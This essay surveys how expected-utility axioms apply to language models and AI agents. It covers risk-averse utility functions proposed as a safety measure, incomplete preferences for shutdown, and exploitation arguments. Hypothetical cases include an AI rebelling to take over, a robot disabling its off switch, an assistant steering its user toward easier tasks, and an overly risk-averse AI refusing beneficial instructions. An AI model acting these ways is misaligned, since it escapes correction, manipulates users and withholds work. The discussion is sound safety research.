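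Other work finds less resemblance to expected utility. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) reports that prospect theory, which describes people as taking more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, often predicts language models' choices. Payne also tested reasoning models and found that much of the variation depended on the scenario. Tak and colleagues used sums of money with no surrounding story, and saw little loss aversion in Qwen3 with reasoning. Models may rely on arithmetic when a question looks like a textbook gamble, but otherwise be influenced by the story.

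Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated or reworded the questions, but a new scenario is a bigger change than a new wording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

### Whether a model uses the utilities that fit it

Meacham and Weisberg criticized the inference that people are maximizers because their choices can be represented that way. People may make the same inference about a model whose choices fit expected utility theory well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the neuroscientist David Marr's example of a cash register. Arithmetic describes what the register computes, and one can check its totals against the axioms of arithmetic without knowing how it works.

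The same is true of tests based on purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that a set of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies a consistency condition. Roughly, if someone's purchases reveal that she likes bundle X at least as much as Y, she must not buy Y when X would have cost less. A machine could meet this condition by looking up stored answers. Finding a fit is even easier when there are several formulas to choose from. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), for example, tries linear, power, quadratic and several other utility functions on the same choices.

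Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence beyond how well the fitted utilities match the models' choices. A simple linear formula applied to a large model's internal activations can predict the utilities of outcomes almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The model therefore contains this information, although this doesn't show that it uses the information to choose. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above the rate expected from guessing among many paintings, but the utilities still don't explain a large minority of the choices.

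The connection is weaker in smaller models. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But its open-ended answers matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that even preferences that fit a utility function very well can fail to motivate a model when researchers offer the preferred outcomes as rewards.

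A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. When they told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, yet its overall score for obeying the axioms fell only modestly. So a model's choices can fit the axioms under each prompt even though its utilities change between prompts.

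Better evidence would come from changing something that should matter under the rule and checking whether the choices change as the rule predicts. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St Petersburg game. A model might bid modestly because its utility function levels off or because it imitates what people usually say, so the study changes the game's structure to see whether the bids still make sense. Researchers could run the same kind of test inside a model by altering the activations that encode an outcome's utility. If the model's choices between lotteries then shifted in proportion to that outcome's probability, that would be good evidence that the model uses expected utility to choose, rather than merely making choices that fit it.

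## Choosing a decision rule for an AI agent

People who choose for themselves can consult their own preferences about how much risk to take, but the designer of an AI agent has to settle this for other people, sometimes millions, before anyone knows which choices the agent will face. If the agent does something intolerable, the designer can change the agent's utilities, the way it estimates probabilities, or the rule that combines the two, and only a change to the rule can involve giving up an axiom.

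### A gamble with a user's money

Suppose an AI agent manages the savings of a user who has $50,000. It can either gain $1,000 for certain or take a gamble with a 0.1% chance of gaining $2,000,000 and otherwise gain nothing. An agent that maximizes expected money takes the gamble, which is worth $2,000 on average. The user will almost certainly get nothing, and she would probably be annoyed to learn that the agent had turned down a certain $1,000.

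| Rule | Value of the sure $1,000 | Value of the gamble | Choice | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected money | 1,000 | 2,000 | gamble | none |
| Maximize the expected logarithm of wealth | 0.0198 | 0.0037 | sure gain | none |
| Risk-weight money with r(p) = p² | 1,000 | 2 | sure gain | independence |
| Ignore chances below 1%, then maximize expected money | 1,000 | 0 | sure gain | independence |

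An agent with wealth of 50,000 can take a sure gain of 1,000 or a gamble with a 0.001 chance of gaining 2,000,000. If its utility is proportional to money, it should gamble, because the expected gain is 2,000. If its utility is logarithmic, as Bernoulli proposed, the sure gain adds ln(51,000/50,000) ≈ 0.0198 to its expected utility, while the gamble adds only 0.001 × ln(2,050,000/50,000) ≈ 0.0037, so it should refuse the gamble. Both choices satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, so disliking the gamble is no reason to drop one. The mistake was to make the agent's utility proportional to money.

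The rules differ in how large the chance of winning must be before the agent accepts the gamble. It accepts above 0.05% under expected money, above about 0.53% under logarithmic utility, from 1% under the rule that ignores small chances, and above about 2.2% under risk-weighting. But asking the user for her threshold won't reveal whether she accepts independence, because any threshold she names fits some utility function.

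Evidence against independence takes at least two choices. The risk-weighting agent prefers a 3% chance of $2,000,000, which it values at 1,800, to a sure $1,000. Now suppose that the user has a 90% chance of getting $1,000 whatever the agent does, and that the agent's choice matters only in the remaining 10% of cases. Choosing the gamble gives her a 90.3% chance of at least $1,000 and a 0.3% chance of $2,000,000, which the agent values at

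0.903² × 1,000 + 0.003² × 1,999,000 ≈ 833.

The agent now prefers the sure $1,000, although independence requires the same choice in both cases. If a user saw the two problems side by side and still wanted both answers, no utility function could represent her preferences by expected utility, and the agent's designer would have a reason to consider a decision rule without independence.

### Faults that come from training

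Designers usually train agents on rewards or examples instead of writing down a utility function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward differs from what the designer wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the right rewards during training.

Either fault could make an agent take the gamble. A designer who rewards the agent for money has misspecified the goal. But suppose the designer correctly rewards the logarithm of wealth and trains the agent only on gains of up to $1,000. For someone with $50,000, the logarithm is almost a straight line over that range. A gain of $1,000 adds 0.0198, and twice the amount added by a gain of $500 is 0.0199. An agent that had learned to maximize expected money would therefore make nearly all the right choices in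 training. The two goals lead to substantially different choices only at much higher stakes. A gain of $2,000,000 adds 3.7 to the logarithm, but would add 40 if the straight line continued.

The agent's probabilities can also be wrong, and searching through many options makes such errors more likely to affect its choice. Suppose an agent looks at 10,000 gambles, each with a 0.01% chance of $2,000,000, worth $200 on average. It estimates the chance correctly in 99% of cases and overestimates it tenfold in the rest. About 100 of the gambles will then seem to be worth $2,000, and an agent that maximizes expected money will prefer one of these to the sure $1,000, even though most of its estimates are correct.

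A more cautious rule would also have refused these gambles, but it could hide the faulty estimates from the designer, and they could still do harm elsewhere, for instance by making a dangerous action look safe. It is better to find the fault, and the designer can start by giving the agent the true probabilities. If the bad choice disappears, the estimates were at fault. If it persists, the designer can compare the agent's choices between simple gambles with the user's. There is reason to doubt an axiom only if no utility function fits what the user wants on reflection.

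### Proxies and tools

Whether an agent should share its user's attitude to risk depends on what the agent is for. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán distinguish two models in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). A *proxy agent* represents its user and should take the risks she would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means of getting good results, so its developers may set its attitude to risk or limit which attitudes users can choose.

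Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and they have a 50% chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre restaurant. They write that expected utility theory cannot account for this sort of difference, but add in a footnote that this is not strictly true, because one can build risk aversion into the utilities.

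If Kate's utilities for no dinner, the mediocre restaurant and the new one are 0, 6 and 10, booking a table maximizes her expected utility. She breaks the rule only on its given-value reading, which fixes her utilities as the values she places on each dinner. An AI assistant can therefore choose for Kate here without giving up an axiom.

Asking whether a user cares about risk for its own sake helps decide between the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious person whose financial adviser puts all her retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. She has lost nothing if caution was only her strategy for having enough money. But if she minds having such risks taken with her savings, the adviser has deprived her of something even though the bet paid off, and she needs a proxy.

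Retirement plans are a good example of the tool model. In a table that Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one returned 10% a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Savers choose among the portfolios, but experts decide which ones to offer, and none is all stocks or all bonds.

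Many arrangements lie between the two models. A developer might let an agent copy its user within limits, so that a self-driving car doesn't learn to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Developers who take more control also take on more responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla crashed, and they suggest that it could make sense to hold the driver accountable if he had been told to supervise the car. In the other, a Google self-driving car hit a bus, and Google, which monitored how the car drove, accepted some of the responsibility.

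Designers have the best reason to consider abandoning independence when an agent acts as its user's proxy. If the user stands by the common choices in Allais's problem, an agent that always obeys independence will sometimes choose what she would reject. But many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices once they saw a conflict with an axiom they had accepted, so a good proxy would show its user any such conflict before learning from her answers.

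### One user or a million

A designer controls many agents at once, which may be a reason to ignore what individual users would do. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an artificial agent should act as a "moral proxy" for its user or for the designers and regulators who control all such agents. She notes that AI design normally assumes the given-value reading, with the designer's objective as the fixed scale of value.

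In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where the team will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. To maximize the expected number of lives saved, the centre must choose the second. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that doing so seems neither irrational nor immoral. The centre would still have to choose the second if the chance of saving three were only 34%, which is an average of 1.02 lives saved.

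From the designer's perspective, though, this is one of many similar choices. Thoma argues that risk neutrality is then the only reasonable policy, because it almost certainly has better results overall. In 1,000 independent cases with a 50% chance of success, taking the risk saves about 1,500 people instead of 1,000, and it almost certainly won't save fewer. The number of cases needed depends on the odds. With a 34% chance of success, the risky policy has only about a two-in-three chance of saving more people over 1,000 cases, and it takes about 27,000 cases to raise that to 99%.

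The same reasoning gives a bad result for savings. If a million agents take independent $1,000 gambles for a million users, the users together will gain about $2 billion instead of $1 billion, but about 999,000 of them will get nothing. A designer who adds up the users' logarithmic utilities should still take the sure gain for each user. Repetition makes the total more predictable, but it doesn't show that total money is the right thing to maximize. For lives, the total is a much better goal, since someone who might be in either accident is more likely to survive under the risky policy.

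The argument from large numbers also requires the risks to be largely independent. If all million agents bet on the *same* draw, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody gains anything. Copies of one AI model are especially prone to this problem, because if one misjudges a probability, the others probably will too.

Some cautious rules also cause trouble when many agents follow them. If each of 10,000 agents ignores a 0.5% chance of a serious accident, there will be about 50 accidents. A strict limit on harm has to cover all the agents together. To keep the chance of even one accident in 10,000 independent actions below 1%, the designer must limit each action to a risk of about one in a million.

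### What each design gives up

The main options differ in which axioms they sacrifice.

| Design | Axioms given up | Best case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Concave or bounded utility | none | It can refuse long shots without exposing the agent to money pumps |
| Risk-weighted rule | independence | It can represent users who stand by Allais's choices |
| Strict limit on the chance of harm | independence and continuity | It works where nobody can say how bad the harm is, or where the law sets a limit |
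| Incomplete preferences | completeness | The agent need not rank being shut down against continuing to run |

A concave utility function, such as the logarithm, rises more slowly as the agent gets more. It is the obvious first choice for the user with $50,000 because it solves her problem without giving up any axiom of expected utility theory. Choosing a risk-weighted rule would require further evidence about what she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against treating any formal theory of risk as the truth when fitting an agent to a user.

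A limit on the chance of harm, like the delivery robot's, often has a practical defence. An operator may have to prove to a regulator that a limit was met, and a penalty that merely makes harm unattractive doesn't provide that proof.

### Risk aversion as a safety measure

The most detailed recent proposal for risk-averse AI keeps all four axioms. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to value additional money and computing power less the more they have. The aim is to make it possible to pay an AI with the wrong goals not to rebel. The recommended utility function is

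u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and a 51% chance of being paid what people promise if it doesn't. It gets nothing if the takeover fails or the promise is broken. Since its utility can't exceed 1, rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5, while a promise of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The promise is better once x reaches about $394, which Forethought converts to a wage of about ten cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe in exchange for not rebelling.

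Repeating a choice doesn't weaken this kind of caution. An agent with α at 0.01 values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it prefers a sure $40. For independent gambles, the exponential function turns sums of winnings into products, so the agent's values for the gambles add up. It therefore values 100 such flips at about $3,800 and prefers a sure $4,000. Forethought counts this as an advantage, because a thousand copies of a cautious AI would have no reason to agree to be reckless together. For ordinary work it can be a serious drawback, because the 100 flips have a 97% chance of paying more than $4,000 and an employer would normally want the agent to take them.

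The same function would be absurd for managing the user's savings. With α at 0.01, an agent would choose a certain $1,000 for her over a 99.9% chance of $2,000,000. That choice obeys every axiom, so obeying the axioms does little to guarantee sensible choices. Forethought grants that such trade-offs seem unwise but intends them only for the AI's own resources. It suggests paying the AI in a way that makes it take reasonable risks with other people's money, much as hedge funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money.

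Incentives of this kind work only if people can eventually judge the results. Forethought admits that this is difficult for research on AI safety, and suggests audits and delayed payment. It also warns against too much risk aversion. If α were 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was equally risk-averse about it, might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this utility function with the goal of maximizing welfare.

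Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether training can produce such preferences. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula with α at 0.01. They then put a description in the instructions of a copy of the model, and trained the original model to respond as the copy would, without seeing the description. They used four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families and excluded choices between two options with stated probabilities from the training.

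All four models followed the description when they could see it. The two Gemma models also learned to match their teachers without the description, while the Qwen models improved much less on average. In the Gemma models, the preference transferred well to choices about computing time, but less well to choices about lives saved and a user's money. The weaker transfer to a user's money may be welcome if the AI is supposed to be cautious only with its own money.

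Some results are more worrying. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which could make delayed payment less effective. Dhoot and colleagues report that earlier work by Zhang and others found only partial transfer from small sums to very large ones. No experiment can safely offer an AI a real chance of taking over the world, so the most important case remains untested.

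The proposal has another practical advantage over risk-weighted rules. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion makes the same choice between two gambles whatever independent risks it already faces. A trainer can therefore mark the agent's answers without knowing what else the agent owns or expects to receive. Under a risk-weighted rule, the right answer may depend on those other holdings and prospects.

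### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

An agent that maximizes a running total of reward usually has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it earns nothing afterwards. Thornley proposes solving this problem by giving agents incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) generalizes his idea by treating shutdown as one of many possible changes to an agent's instructions. The agent has complete preferences among courses of events in which its instructions change in the same way at the same times, but no preferences between courses of events in which the changes or their timing differ.

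Suppose a robot cleans ten rooms if it works until evening, but there is a 50% chance that the staff will switch it off at noon, after four rooms. It can disable the switch, which takes as long as cleaning one room. A robot that maximizes the expected number of rooms disables the switch, because it then cleans nine rooms instead of an expected seven. A robot of the kind Thornley proposes prefers ten rooms by evening to nine by evening, but has no preference between nine by evening and four by noon.

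This isn't enough to make the robot leave the switch alone, since it has no preference against disabling it either. It needs a further rule, such as comparing two plans only for the shutdown times that both could lead to. Here the only such time is the evening. If it is shut down then, the robot will have cleaned ten rooms if it left the switch alone and nine if it disabled it, so it leaves the switch alone. A drawback of this rule is that the robot wouldn't spend any cleaning time on recharging if a flat battery counted as shutdown.

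One could also keep completeness and give the robot extra points for being switched off. With six extra points for a shutdown at noon, both endings are worth ten, and the robot has no reason to spend time on the switch. But the compensation has to be almost exact, because with eight extra points the robot would do better by getting itself switched off. With incomplete preferences, the balance can be less exact, because small improvements to one side don't create a preference where there was none. That is a good reason to consider giving up completeness for an agent with an off switch, and it doesn't depend on any intuition about gambles.

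Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a similar problem in general-purpose assistants. An assistant that gets a separate reward for each task but cares about its total reward has an incentive to persuade its user to set easier tasks. If it had no preferences between different sequences of tasks, it would do each task as well as possible without trying to influence which tasks came next. They admit that it is unclear how to build such incomplete preferences into large systems.

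Their wider case against expected utility theory as a standard for AI is uneven. Their best argument is that rationality doesn't require completeness, which they support with Thornley's and Petersen's replies to the money pump, and that people with values they can't compare may want an AI that doesn't rank those values for them. They also argue that maximizing expected utility is often computationally intractable. That is a reason to accept approximations, but we would still need a rule to approximate, and rules that depend on the whole distribution of outcomes are often harder to compute.

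They also object that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, and that it can describe almost any behaviour, even doing nothing. Both points are correct, but giving up an axiom only expands the set of preferences an agent may have. The second point also suggests that many safe tools need no new axioms. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, one can often describe a simple tool as maximizing a utility function that covers one task and a limited time.

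### Whether capable agents will obey the axioms anyway

Designing an agent to break an axiom may be pointless if competition or further training would make it obey. According to a well-known argument, anyone can exploit an agent that violates the axioms, competent AI systems will avoid exploitation, and so they will act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Bales (2023) rejects this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* but thinks a weaker version may survive.

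There is no true money pump for continuity, and Bales also points out that avoiding exploitation may not be worth the effort. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences and control something it wanted. Such an exploiter could often cheat the agent more easily with lies, threats or better information, all of which also work on perfect expected-utility maximizers. The effort of making an agent's preferences fully coherent could instead go into improving its other abilities. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every member's own ranking is transitive, yet they survive fierce competition.

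Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push advanced AI towards satisfying the axioms, mainly in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation. The push may be stronger for commercial AI agents than for people or boards. Anyone with access to an agent can map its preferences by asking it thousands of questions, and a trade that costs one copy a dollar will probably work on a million others. Ordinary training also pushes agents towards the axioms, because a single reward number already ranks every outcome. If the cleaning robot's trainers reward it for each room it cleans, they teach it to prefer a late shutdown to an early one.

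An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from exploitation with Thornley's policy of refusing anything worse than an option it already turned down, but only if it remembers what it turned down. Many AI agents don't remember earlier sessions. An exploiter could get such an agent to swap a place in the army for one in the priesthood on Monday, and on Tuesday to return to the army at lower pay than it started with. A designer who gives up completeness therefore also needs to give the agent a reliable record of its past choices that its trading partners can't erase.
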